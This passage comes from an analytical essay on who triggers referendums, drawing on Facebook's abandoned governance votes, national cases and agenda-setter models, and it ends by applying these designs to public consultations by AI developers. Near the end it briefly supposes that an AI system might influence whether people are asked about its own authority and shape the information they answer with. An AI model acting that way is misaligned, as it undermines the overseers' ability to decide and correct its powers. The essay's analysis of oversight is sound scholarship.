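Over those 44 months the quorum increased by 243 million votes, or about 5.5 million a month. That monthly increase was eight times the number of people who took part in the largest of the three votes. By the end, a binding result required more than twice as many voters as took part in the American presidential election of November 2012.

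Turnout was far below the quorum even before this growth, at about 0.32% in 2009. At that rate, 1.01 billion users would have cast 3.2 million votes, about 1% of the quorum. The comment trigger stayed at 7,000, so it became easier to reach as the site grew. By December 2012, it required only one comment for every 144,000 users.

After the first vote, Ramasastry (2009) urged Facebook in *The Failure of Facebook's Voter Experiment* to lower the threshold. Even a 1% quorum would have required ten million votes in December 2012, 15 times the number cast. A 0.05% quorum would have made that result binding, but fewer than one user in a thousand would then have decided the rules for everyone.

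The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook vote results* reported one user's reply that 650,000 votes were far more than a pollster needs to measure a whole population's opinion. This is true of a random sample, but these voters chose to take part, and people who disliked the changes were probably more likely to vote. Facebook could have surveyed a random sample of its users to find out how much this affected the result.

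### Why so few people voted

*Effective Voice* (2020) lists possible causes of the low turnout in 2009, including laziness, ignorance of the vote, the obscurity of terms of service and dislike of both options. Another likely cause is that voting seemed pointless because nobody expected the result to bind the company.

Publicity clearly had some effect on turnout. In 2009 Facebook put messages at the top of everyone's profile, and turnout was several times higher than in either later vote. In June 2012, Schaeffer (2012) complained in *Your Voice–Your Vote?* that Facebook notified only the followers of its site governance page, about two million people. Schrems said the company in effect "hid the polling center". Facebook replied that it had displayed notices about the vote nearly a billion times.

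Facebook emailed more than a billion users about the December vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*. The number of votes almost doubled but was still less than 0.1% of the membership. Better publicity could therefore have raised turnout considerably and still left it far below 30%.

In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos used software to group 5,269 comments from around the time of the last vote by topic. One common complaint was a lack of notice. Some users had found Facebook's message in a spam folder, or only after voting had closed.

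Critics pointed out that Facebook knew how to reach people when it wanted to. On the day of the presidential election, it showed every adult user in the United States a prominent message encouraging them to vote. BuzzFeed thought Facebook could easily have persuaded 300 million people to take part in its own vote. That seems optimistic, because most Americans already cared who would be president, while few people care about terms of service.

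The ballot did little to help users who did care. In June 2012 the proposed policy alone was 37,000 characters long, and Schaeffer noted that voters had to compare it with the old one themselves. They also had to accept or reject the documents as a whole.

### What the researchers predicted

Before the first vote, five computer scientists at Cambridge called the scheme "democracy theatre" in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme* (Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues, 2009). They warned that Facebook would choose the alternatives, the timing and the amount of publicity, so it could offer meaningless choices or hide the ballot where few would find it.

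Some of their fears did not come true. They thought Facebook might count dormant accounts as active to raise the quorum, but it kept to the 30-day definition. They also thought it might propose changes so often that users would tire of voting, but Engelmann and colleagues found that only two of the 11 proposals after the first vote attracted enough comments to trigger a vote.

Their main prediction was right, though. Users could trigger a vote, but Facebook wrote the question, ran the vote and set the quorum. The outside auditor prevented fraud in the count but had no say over any of these.

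### The vote to end the votes

On 21 November 2012, the day before Thanksgiving, Facebook proposed to abolish the voting system. The same package would let Facebook share data with affiliates such as Instagram and replace a setting that controlled who could send users messages. People had a week to comment and left more than 20,000 comments, enough to trigger a vote on the package. Voting ran from 3 to 10 December.

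Voters chose the existing documents by 589,141 to 79,731. The next day, Elliot Schrage (2012), a vice president of the company, announced in *Our Site Governance Vote* that Facebook would adopt the new ones immediately. He pointed out that less than 1% of users had voted.

Because the package combined several changes, nobody can tell how many voters were defending the voting system and how many objected to the data sharing. The voting system probably mattered to many of them, since Schrage (2012) acknowledged in *Responding to Your Feedback* that most comments were about the changes to site governance.

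Facebook's voting scheme was formally better protected than Britain's 2011 law on EU referendums. Parliament could repeal that law without asking voters, whereas Facebook's users could force a vote on repealing the scheme. However, that vote was subject to the same 30% quorum as any other.

Facebook's main reason for abolishing the votes was that the comment trigger had rewarded quantity over quality (Schrage 2012, *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*). According to Ortutay (2012, *Facebook proposes to end voting on privacy issues*), users tended to leave objections of one or two words, and Schrems's supporters had pasted the same text thousands of times.

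This description was accurate, but it is a weak argument for abolishing the votes. The rule counted comments, so campaigners tried to produce as many as possible. Signatures on a petition are repetitive too, and nobody expects them to contain useful suggestions. Facebook could have added a button for demanding a vote and kept the comments for discussion.

The company had given another reason in June, when Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that regulators in the United States and Ireland now held it to account in ways they had not in 2009. This reason is stronger, because the Irish audit had forced changes and the votes never did. But regulators enforce the law, and users may also disagree with a company's legal policies.

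EPIC and the Center for Digital Democracy, another campaign group, asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the proposal. Rainey Reitman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agreed that the voting system did not work, because a 30% turnout was "simply impossible", but she said the early votes showed that users did not want to lose their say (Transcend's *Facebook's Privacy Vote*).

Frazier (2024), in *Imagining a Roadmap to User-Led Governance of Meta*, disagrees with some later writers who blamed users for not voting. He calls the scheme "dupe process", meaning it looked fair but was very unlikely to change anything. He notes that Chicago did not abolish elections when only 35% of residents voted in a runoff. The comparison is generous to Facebook's users, whose turnout was several hundred times lower. His criticism that the company abolished the system without exploring alternatives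 is more convincing, especially as Ullyot had raised the possibility in 2009 of a lower quorum.

Ordinary protests had achieved more than the votes. EPIC recalled that Facebook had backed down over Beacon, an advertising scheme, in 2007 after 50,000 people signed a petition, and over its terms of service in 2009. In December 2012 Facebook went ahead despite nearly 590,000 votes against its proposals. Press coverage and the threat of legal action probably helped the earlier protests, but the voting system also gave Facebook a new defence, that it had followed its own rules. Bonneau and colleagues had suggested that the scheme might protect Facebook from criticism in the media.

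### What replaced the votes

Facebook kept the seven-day comment period and promised to notify users of changes by email and other means. It also introduced webcasts with its chief privacy officer, Erin Egan, and a page where people could send her questions. Users could comment on changes the company proposed, but no number of comments would trigger a vote.

In 2020 the company, now called Meta, set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. Users can appeal to the board about particular posts but cannot use it to demand a vote on Meta's rules. The board's policy recommendations do not bind the company. A law journal article, *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, describes the board as existing "at the whim of its creator".

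Frazier wants users to join large groups that send delegates to a council with real power over Meta's terms and policies. Hundreds of millions of people would then not have to vote on long documents. But Meta would have to agree to create the council, and he thinks it would probably do so only if it expected to attract more users.

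## What the cases show when compared

Like Facebook, national authorities have relied on powers other than the power to trigger a referendum. The table shows who holds each power in the main designs, with an example of how the authority with a stake in the outcome evaded a vote or lost control of one.

| Design | Who triggers | Who writes the proposal | Who validates | Quorum | Binding? | How the authority evaded or lost control |
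|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 11 | President, once government or parliament proposes it | Government or parliament | Constitutional Council, whose power to stop a vote is disputed | None | Yes | Sarkozy signed the Lisbon Treaty without a vote |
| France, shared initiative | A fifth of parliament, then a tenth of voters | Members of parliament | Constitutional Council | None | Yes | Parliament can cancel the vote by debating the bill |
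| Ireland | Any constitutional amendment | Usually the government | Courts, if somebody sues | None | Yes | A court blocked ratification in 1987 |
| Denmark, section 20 | A transfer of powers that lacks a five-sixths majority | Government and parliament | Mostly the government's own lawyers | No votes from 30% of the electorate | Yes | Ministers found that the Lisbon Treaty transferred nothing |
| Denmark, section 42 | A third of parliament | Parliament's majority | The constitution lists excluded subjects | Same | Yes | The majority lost four laws in 1963 |
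| Switzerland, optional referendum | 50,000 voters or eight cantons | Parliament | Municipalities and the Federal Chancellery | None | Yes | Parliament declared laws urgent |
| Switzerland, popular initiative | 100,000 voters | Citizens | Parliament | None, but most cantons must agree | Yes | Voters ended the urgency loophole in 1949 |
| Italy, repeal | 500,000 voters or five regions | Citizens choose what to delete | Two courts | Turnout above half | Yes | Governing parties urged people not to vote |
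| Slovenia, rejective referendum | 40,000 voters | Parliament | Parliament, then the Constitutional Court | No votes from 20% of the electorate | Yes | The coalition called a mixed law a tax law, and lost in court |
| Slovenia, consultative referendum | Parliament's majority | The same majority | Parliament | None | No | The coalition lost one of its three questions |
| Venezuela, recall | 20% of voters | The constitution fixes the question | National Electoral Council | 25% turnout | Yes | The council delayed the petition, then suspended it |
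| Facebook | 7,000 comments | Facebook | Facebook, with an outside auditor for the count | 30% of active users | Only above the quorum | The company ignored two defeats |

These cases help show how authorities try to get their way, but they cannot show how often authorities succeed, because most involve a dispute that attracted attention. When citizens can trigger a referendum, the authority uses whatever it still controls, which was the checking of signatures in Venezuela, the quorum in Italy and the list of subjects closed to referendums in Slovenia. Slovenia's coalition failed, as Irish ministers did in 1987, because a court outside its control had the final say. Danish ministers also faced a court, but it left most of the interpretation to them.

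The formal rules for gatekeepers explain less of their behavior than one might expect. The Swiss parliament judges initiatives against itself but has rarely invalidated one, while Venezuela's electoral council, which is supposed to be non-partisan, stopped the recall petition. One likely reason for the Swiss parliament's restraint is that no single party controls it and most parties expect to use initiatives themselves.

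Only the Swiss popular initiative lets citizens both trigger a vote and write the whole proposal. A simple model from economics helps explain why that combination matters.

### What the power to write the question is worth

In the late 1970s the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied votes in which one actor makes voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Hug cites their work as evidence that such an actor can get results far from what the majority wants.

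The simplest version represents policy, such as the level of a tax, as a point on a line from 0 to 100. Everyone has a favourite point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The median voter has half the electorate on each side, so a proposal passes if the median voter prefers it to the status quo. If the median voter is at *M* and the status quo is *d* points away, any proposal between *M* − *d* and *M* + *d* will pass.

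Suppose the status quo is 70, the median voter is at 50, parliament is at 60 and the executive is at 20.

- If parliament has to agree, it will accept anything from 50 to 70. The executive therefore proposes 50, which happens to be the median voter's favourite.
- If the executive can call a referendum and write the question, it needs the voters' approval instead. They will accept anything from 30 to 70, so it proposes 30 (or a fraction more, to break the tie).

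The referendum makes the executive 20 points better off. It leaves the median voter 20 points from the law, the same distance as before the change. The median voter would have been better off without a referendum.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) explains this result with the idea of a veto player, an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Parliament is normally a veto player, but an executive that can call a binding vote on its own text does not need parliament's consent. De Gaulle used Article 11 this way in 1962.

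An unpopular status quo makes the power more valuable. If the existing rule were at 90, voters would accept anything from 10 to 90, and the executive could get the rule it prefers, 20. If the existing rule were at 50, no proposal could beat it.

If the executive also controls parliament, it can pass any law it likes, and without a referendum it will set the law at 20. A mandatory referendum limits the executive to 30, because voters would rather keep 70 than accept anything below 30. A rejective referendum has the same effect if collecting signatures takes no money or effort, since somebody would challenge a law at 20 and win.

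A popular initiative does more. If the law is at 30, citizens can propose 40, and others can then propose 45. The proposals stop only at 50, which no other proposal can beat, so the executive might as well pass 50 itself.

Collecting signatures does cost something, of course. Suppose the organisers share the median voter's views, and the effort is as bad for them as having the law move a certain number of points away from their favourite. The executive can then pass the following laws without provoking a challenge:

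| Rule | No cost | Cost of 5 points | Cost of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referendum | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mandatory referendum | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Rejective referendum | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Popular initiative | 50 | 45 | 40 |

When collecting signatures is a 10-point burden, organisers gain nothing from a rejective referendum here, because it would only replace a law 30 points from their favourite with one 20 points away. An initiative is still worth organising, because they can replace the law with exactly what they want. The mandatory referendum isn't affected, since nobody has to collect signatures for it.

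The organisers' views also matter. For a group at 80, getting rid of a law at 20 is worth far more than 10 points, and its challenge would restore the rejective referendum's full effect. The same group is more dangerous if it can write the proposal. Voters whose only alternative is the law at 20 would accept anything up to 80, so the group could replace one extreme law with another.

Tsebelis thinks policy could swing between extremes where campaigns can pay people to collect signatures, because the groups most willing to pay tend to be those furthest from the status quo. He considers volunteers a better filter, since they will only work for a proposal that many people care strongly about. But he sees no obvious protection on polarised issues, where both extremes may have enough volunteers.

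### Where the assumptions fail

Unlike the executive in the model, real leaders do not know exactly what voters will accept, as de Gaulle found out in 1969 and Noboa in 2025. Some may even call a vote they expect to lose. *Dealers of Direct Democracy* (Singh 2025) models a leader seeking re-election who can use a referendum either to gain popularity or to settle an awkward issue before the election. If most voters vote on the issue itself, leaders call referendums they are likely to win. If most follow their party, a leader whose position is unpopular may risk a vote, because even a defeat removes the issue from the campaign.

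Voters also consider more than the distance between two policies. Gherghina and Qvortrup examined constitutional referendums around the world from 1980 to 2022 and found that support depended partly on economic conditions, according to Egger and Magni-Berton. A government might therefore win a referendum on a bad proposal because the economy is doing well.

A single line is often too simple, because one proposal can combine several issues, as Facebook's last package did. With three or more options, there may be no stable majority. Suppose three equally large groups rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of voters prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so whoever chooses which two options go on the ballot can decide the winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and Setälä uses it to question whether a referendum result can be called the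 will of the majority.

*Veto Players and Referendums Around the World* (Hug and Tsebelis, 2002) extends the model to several issues at once. The main results of the simple version still hold, for a reason Tsebelis gives in his own paper. With two issues, policy is a point on a plane instead of a line. The proposals that can defeat the status quo all lie within a circle around the centre of the electorate. The circle's radius is *d* + 2*r*, where *d* is the distance from that centre to the status quo and *r* is the radius of a small central area called the yolk. In an electorate of millions, *r* is close to zero. The circle is then much like the range from 30 to 70, and whoever writes the question can pick the point in it that suits them best.

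The model also assumes that everyone votes, that the count is honest and that the authority carries out the result. Italy's boycotts break the first assumption. *Theories of Referendum and the Analysis of Agenda-Setting* (Setälä, 1997) gives an extreme example of a vote that measured nothing. In October 1995, Iraqi officials announced that 99.96% of voters had supported Saddam Hussein. Even a successful popular initiative may not produce the policy it proposed, as happened after the Swiss immigration vote of 2014.

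### Testing the model

The model's warning is about elected representatives, who can start the process in 131 of the 171 countries with some form of direct democracy, according to International IDEA data in Singh. National popular initiatives are much rarer. Setälä classified the rules of 22 established democracies in the 1990s and found that 15 had optional or ad hoc referendums, while only Switzerland had a national popular initiative.

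The theory of how referendum rules affect policy is hard to test by comparing countries. Hug and Tsebelis collected referendum rules from around the world, used their model to predict how each type would affect policy, and compared the predictions with existing studies. They concluded that the predictions were largely correct. That is encouraging, but other researchers had designed those studies for different purposes. Hug later noted that in the early 1990s only six of 161 countries let citizens propose a law or constitutional amendment for a national vote. Five of the six also let citizens challenge laws that parliament had passed, so researchers could hardly separate the effects of the two rights.

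American states offer a better comparison, because only about half of them have the popular initiative. Matsusaka compared state policies with majority opinion on ten issues and found that they matched only 59% of the time, but more often in states with the initiative, as the model predicts. Patrick O'Mahen (2024) found that abortion restrictions, which most Americans oppose, were less likely to pass in states with direct democracy. However, voters in the states that adopted the initiative a century ago may have differed from other Americans in ways that still affect policy.

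The political scientists Lucas Leemann and Fabio Wasserfallen compared Swiss cantons and found that stronger direct democracy brought policy closer to public opinion, especially where politicians and the public disagreed. This fits the model, in which an executive at 50 would pass the median voter's favourite policy under any rule. Cantons are a weaker test than American states, though. Hug points out that they all have a good deal of direct democracy, and that the differences between them partly follow the language regions.

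Markus Wagner's 2025 study, which Egger and Magni-Berton summarise, linked 399 survey questions to Swiss policy between 1972 and 2017 to see whose preferences prevailed. Popular initiatives put proposals on the agenda that people with average incomes and education wanted, and referendums meant that elites were not the only ones who could block change. But only the preferences of affluent and highly educated people had an independent effect on which proposals became law, as in every other country that researchers have studied.

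Other research has compared the kinds of questions that elites and citizens put to voters. One dataset covers 461 European referendums between 1793 and 2019, of which elites called 238 and citizens 223. It must leave out many Swiss votes, because Swiss citizens alone have forced more than 223 referendums. Domestic policy, meaning the constitution, the political system and internal affairs, was the subject of 54% of the referendums called by elites and 48% of those called by citizens.

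Elites and citizens differed in when they asked about domestic policy. If a country had held a referendum in the previous five years, elites were about 1.5 times more likely to ask about domestic policy than about something else, and citizens about 1.5 times less likely. Elites in less democratic countries also preferred domestic questions. Under coalition governments, both groups asked about domestic policy more often, elites about twice as often and citizens about 1.5 times as often.

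One explanation is that elites who win a referendum on their own system of government are tempted to hold another. Silagadze and Gherghina found that 95% of referendums in authoritarian regimes pass, so leaders there have little reason to stop. But these figures cover only referendums that took place, so they cannot show why a leader called a vote instead of passing a law, or how many votes a leader avoided.

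### From below, and binding

Cheneval and el-Wakil (2018), in *The Institutional Design of Referendums*, argue that referendums can strengthen democracy when people outside government launch them and the results are legally binding. With supporting reasons from other writers, the argument goes as follows:

1. Referendums differ so much in design that it makes little sense to be for or against all of them.
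2. They work alongside elections and parliaments, so one should ask whether a particular design improves the whole system. Hug agrees, and criticises both sides of the older debate for treating referendums as an alternative to representative government.
3. If only those in power can launch a vote, they will tend to ask when they expect the answer to help them. A vote launched from below can take place against their wishes.
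4. If the result does not bind, the authority can still decide whether to follow it, and the public has gained only an opinion poll.
5. A referendum is therefore most likely to improve the system when it is both bottom-up and binding.

The third premise has plenty of support in the cases, most clearly in Slovenia's votes of October 2026.

Research on party strategy supports the fourth premise. Peter Buisseret and Richard Van Weelden (2025) built a formal model, described by Egger and Magni-Berton, in which parties can call binding or consultative referendums. A binding referendum settles an issue, which can help a party that is divided over it. A consultative one leaves the issue open, so a weak party may call it just to split a stronger opponent. The parties then adjust their positions to the result, and policy can end up further from what voters want on every issue. A binding vote brings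 policy closer to public opinion on the issue in question but can move it further away on others.

The argument for bottom-up, binding referendums has two gaps. First, it leaves out mandatory referendums, which neither citizens nor leaders launch. Ireland's rule has restrained governments well, so a trigger can be independent without being in citizens' hands. Second, being bottom-up and binding is not enough. Italy's repeal votes and Venezuela's recall are both, yet the authorities used the quorum to defeat most of the Italian votes since 1997 and the electoral council to defeat the Venezuelan one. The argument would also need to cover validation and quorums.

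### Condorcet's plan of 1793

The idea of letting citizens trigger a referendum dates back to the French Revolution. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had argued that the people are sovereign and that a government only carries out their laws. But in his scheme the people assembled on fixed dates or when officials summoned them, and those officials might be the ones abusing their power.

Condorcet, who was a mathematician as well as a politician, proposed a solution in his draft constitution of 1793. McKay (2023), in *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, describes the procedure, which Condorcet called the censure of the people:

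1. A citizen who wants to change a law, or to propose a new one, collects 50 signatures. These prove only that the request deserves a hearing.
2. The local assembly of voters meets the next Sunday to consider it.
3. If the assembly agrees, the proposal goes to the other assemblies in the district and then to those in the wider region.
4. With enough support there, it reaches the national legislature, which decides whether to take it up.
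5. If the legislature refuses, every local assembly in France considers the same question.
6. If the voters side with the legislature, the proposal fails. If they disagree, the legislature has lost the nation's trust, and voters elect a new one.
7. The new legislature considers the question again, and voters can challenge its answer in the same way.

Condorcet's plan set a very low threshold for starting the process compared with modern designs. It also would have made legislators lose their seats if voters overruled them, which does not happen in Switzerland or Italy. Condorcet wanted every local assembly of voters to answer the same yes-or-no question so that their votes could be added together.

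The plan never took effect. A few years later, Napoleon Bonaparte used popular votes for the opposite purpose. In one, he asked the French to let him exceed the constitutional limit on his term as consul. He changed the question his Council of State had recommended. Voters signed a register under yes or no, so the authorities could see who had opposed him.

McKay traces both traditions to Rousseau but thinks Condorcet's is more faithful to him, because it lets citizens check the government without making every decision themselves. Condorcet's is also closer to what Cheneval and el-Wakil recommend. Their critics have raised four main objections, all of which also apply to Condorcet's plan.

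### Paid signatures

In practice, only those with enough money may be able to trigger a citizen-initiated referendum. *Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots* describes billionaires and organisations such as the Realtors Association spending as much as $2 million to get a proposal onto California's ballot.

A wealthy group can pay to put its own question on the ballot, but it cannot buy the result. It can still get a policy well away from the median voter's position, like the group at 80 in the example, because voters may prefer its proposal to the existing law even if they would like other possible changes more.

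Competition is a better remedy. Tsebelis suggests that once somebody triggers a vote, others should be able to add rival proposals with fewer signatures. An organiser who expects a moderate rival has to propose something moderate too. In the example, another group could offer 50 and beat the proposal at 80. Switzerland already lets parliament make a counter-proposal, but parliament is the authority that citizens are trying to overrule.

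A citizens' assembly, a panel chosen by lot, could instead draft the rival text. This is most attractive where politicians have a conflict of interest, such as over electoral rules. It would work only if the panel's text could go to voters without needing parliament's approval. Irish voters, for example, never got to vote on the stronger wording on care that their citizens' assembly had recommended. John Gastil and Robert Richards have proposed a compromise in which the assembly's text goes on the ballot unless a majority in parliament votes to stop it.

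### Majorities and minorities

In November 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters approved a popular initiative to ban the building of minarets, when the country had only four. The government and most members of parliament opposed the ban, but parliament had accepted the initiative as valid because it broke none of the mandatory rules of international law. About 5% of the population was Muslim, and many Muslims could not vote because they were foreign citizens. Two years later the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear complaints against the ban, ruling that it had not directly affected the complainants.

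The vote was citizen-initiated and binding, so it is a serious problem for the argument. A government that could have refused to hold the vote would have protected the minority better.

Defenders of citizens' triggers can point out that they do not usually have this effect. Anna Krämling (2024), whose work Egger and Magni-Berton review, examined more than 500 referendums and found that ethnic and sexual minorities gained from direct democracy on the whole. They benefited most when results were binding and no quorum or special majority applied. In 2021, for example, opponents of Switzerland's same-sex marriage law forced a vote on it, and 64.1% of voters approved it.

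They can also point out that governments target minorities even when no petition is involved. The French parliament banned full-face veils in public in 2010 without a referendum. In Slovenia, the governing coalition took away some foreigners' local voting rights and then called its own referendum on the subject.

These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. An average over 500 votes is little comfort to Swiss Muslims. Majorities also seem particularly reluctant to share the vote itself. In 1959, Swiss men voted against giving women the vote. Anna Maria Koukal, Patricia Schafer and Reiner Eichenberger (2024) studied Swiss referendums on lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 and found that direct democracy made existing voters less willing to extend their rights to others.

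The obvious safeguard is to let a court reject initiatives that violate basic rights, but this makes the gatekeeper more powerful. A court with a broad power to protect minorities could also use it to protect the government. Limiting the court to a short written list of protected rights would carry less risk than giving it a general power to refuse unsuitable questions.

### What voters know

Critics from Max Weber to Robert Dahl have doubted that ordinary citizens can master complicated policy. Hug gives the standard answer that people who cannot judge a single policy are no better equipped to judge a government responsible for hundreds of them. Voters can rely on shortcuts, such as the advice of a party they trust, in both referendums and elections.

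el-Wakil, in *How Competent Should Voters be in Referendum Processes?*, goes further and argues that voters have no greater duty to be informed in a referendum than in an election. A decision on a policy is not necessarily harder or more important than one on a candidate, and in both cases voters represent only themselves. The people who sign a petition are different, she argues, because they authorise a group to put a question to everyone else. They should have enough information to justify signing.

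Expecting signatories to consider a proposal carefully is useful, since a petition signed carelessly wastes everyone's time. But this expectation is hard to reconcile with how campaigns collect signatures. A paid collector outside a supermarket has no reason to explain a proposal properly, and a website that lets people sign in a minute may be no better. A fairly long collection period would help by giving signatories time to hear the other side.

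The evidence on voters is mixed but mostly encouraging. Cheryl Boudreau and Scott MacKenzie studied real American ballots and found that people regularly picked the option closest to their own position, even without extra information. Antoine Petitpas and Pascal Sciarini followed voters through four campaigns, two in Switzerland and two in California. As the campaigns went on, voters knew more and their votes better matched their policy preferences, though California's crowded ballots made this harder.

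In a third study, however, an experiment on a Californian initiative about sports betting, people who changed their minds tended to follow their party, regardless of what the facts they had just read implied. This is a weakness, though the same people also follow their party in elections.

The authorities can also confuse voters themselves, as the Swiss government did before the 2016 vote on married couples' taxes. Voters needed better information from the government or from an independent source.

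### The pull of the status quo

Citizens with a veto may use it to keep things as they are. In Tsebelis's terms, a rejective referendum makes the electorate a veto player, and policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences diverge. He does not call this good or bad in itself, since whether people see it as stability or gridlock depends on whether they like the existing policy.

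The objection is strongest where organised groups benefit from the existing rules. In a study of nearly 1,000 American cities between 2006 and 2018, Miley Liu (2025) found that those with direct democracy were more likely to restrict building. The restrictions suited homeowners more than renters, especially in poorer cities.

A veto can also change how parliament works. Sven Feldmann modelled a legislature whose bargains citizens could overturn and found that its members had less reason to become experts, because citizens might undo months of committee work. Hug wonders whether this helps explain why Switzerland, which votes more often than any other country, has a parliament of part-time politicians.

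Popular initiatives are the main answer to this objection, since they let citizens change the law as well as block changes to it. In the earlier example, the status quo is 70 and the median voter is at 50. If the executive controls parliament and wants 80, a rejective referendum would stop it from raising the law to 80, but the law would stay at 70 because nobody in power would propose anything lower. With an initiative, citizens could propose 50 themselves.

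Initiatives rarely pass, even in Switzerland. Some lead to a compromise without a vote, but the low success rate suggests that citizens do not use the initiative to overturn policy at every opportunity.

Someone who worries more about reckless change than about stagnation might still prefer to give citizens only a veto, as Slovenia does. But under this design, as under Nauru's rule, an authority can protect the powers it already has by proposing nothing.

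## How the trigger designs would apply to AI systems

AI developers can also protect their powers by proposing nothing. They decide how their systems behave, and the public has mostly had a direct say only when a company or government chose to ask. A developer that consults people about its AI is an authority with a stake in the outcome.

When the question is about an AI system's own authority, such as whether it may take over decisions that officials used to make, the system may influence whether people are asked at all. They may also rely on it for the information they need to answer.

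### What developers have asked the public

The main consultations since 2023 have had similar origins and similarly weak effects.

| Exercise | Who started it | Who wrote the questions | What the results did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | The organisers wrote 21 examples, and participants added over 1,000 statements | Shaped a test model |
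| Community Forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024 | Meta | Meta, working with Stanford University | Informed Meta |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI chose the examples that people judged | OpenAI adopted some changes and set others aside |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Stanford, with six companies | Stanford and the companies, with outside experts checking the briefing | Informed the companies |

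Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave participants the most control over the text. It wanted a constitution, a list of principles for training a model, that reflected the views of about 1,000 American adults. Participants voted on 21 example statements and on each other's statements. Principles in Anthropic's existing constitution directly inspired seven of the examples (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The examples probably made little difference, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them.

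The organisers had more influence over which statements were kept. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, removed those that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. It made these decisions alone but followed criteria set in advance, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*.

Software then sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 70% of participants, of whom 95% agree with a statement, and the other has 30%, of whom only half agree. Overall support is 81.5%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the statement would fall below the effective cut-off of 0.723 and fail. Like the Swiss double majority, this protects a minority from being outvoted. The organisers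 set the cut-off to allow the public the same number of distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which had 95.

Nothing obliged Anthropic to use the result in its products, though it later used one clause to train a model it released.

OpenAI kept more control over the questions. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and asked them to rank four possible answers to each prompt it had selected. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and found about 80% agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, researchers and software drafted changes for internal review. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that public feedback can prompt a change but staff approve it.

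Meta's forums brought together representative samples of the public to discuss a topic and answer a survey. The 2023 forum discussed principles for chatbots. Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, wrote that Meta published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could also use them. In the 2024 forum, participants discussed how AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, should personalise their services and interact with people, according to *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

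The Industry-Wide Forum gave any single company slightly less control over the trigger. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, the lab convened the forum, and academics and campaign groups checked the briefing materials for balance. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, were cautious about letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but were more open to it if an agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the exercise public consultation and makes no commitment to follow the results.

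According to Meta, 550 people in another forum that month discussed who should decide the rules for wearable devices. A company can therefore ask the public who should have power over it and still decide what to do with the answer.

Governments have not done much better when they called the consultations themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three government consultations on AI policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely, and officials gave little sign of acting on what they heard.

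### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to compare such exercises. Their framework has six levels, which measure how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. They have in mind mainly panels of people chosen by lot, but the levels also fit referendums. With rules on how an AI may persuade people as the example, the levels work like this:

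- **Level 0:** The company writes the rules alone.
- **Level 1:** The company starts a process when it wants to, chooses the subject and treats the outcome as advice.
- **Level 2:** Participants produce finished rules. These take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The company cannot veto the rules, provided they are feasible and within the agreed subject.
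- **Level 4:** The company commits itself in advance to start a binding process whenever a certain condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model.
- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies also decide when processes should start and how they should work.

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at Level 1 and say Anthropic's exercise arguably reached it. OpenAI's exercise also seems to belong there, since the company chose the subject and reviewed the results. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 on individual posts, where its decisions bind the company, but only Level 1 on general policy. The levels measure the transfer of power, not the quality of the process, and the board was never meant to represent the public.

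The comparison with national referendums is an inference. Level 1 resembles a consultative top-down referendum, Level 3 a binding one, and Level 4 a mandatory one. Citizen-initiated referendums have no level of their own, but a developer could make a certain number of signatures the condition for triggering a vote at Level 4, or the bodies at Level 5 could create such a rule.

The order of the levels has a weakness, because a company can reach Level 3 while still deciding whether to ask the public anything. It could accept binding decisions on its chatbot's tone of voice and never consult anyone about releasing a dangerous model. Participants at Level 3 can't choose the subject, although they do write the decision themselves, which gives them more power than voters who can only accept or reject a president's text.

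A Level 4 promise is also only as secure as the rule behind it, as Facebook's users discovered. The framework therefore separately assesses whether an authority can legally and technically bind itself. It also includes a warning against binding an authority to a process that is easy to manipulate or leaves participants badly informed.

### When an AI system asks about its own authority

Each of the main designs has an equivalent for an AI system, though these are also inferences. In a top-down design, the system consults people when it judges that doing so would be useful. In a mandatory design, listed changes in the system's authority cannot take effect without approval. In a citizen-initiated design, a set number of affected people can force a review or reversal.

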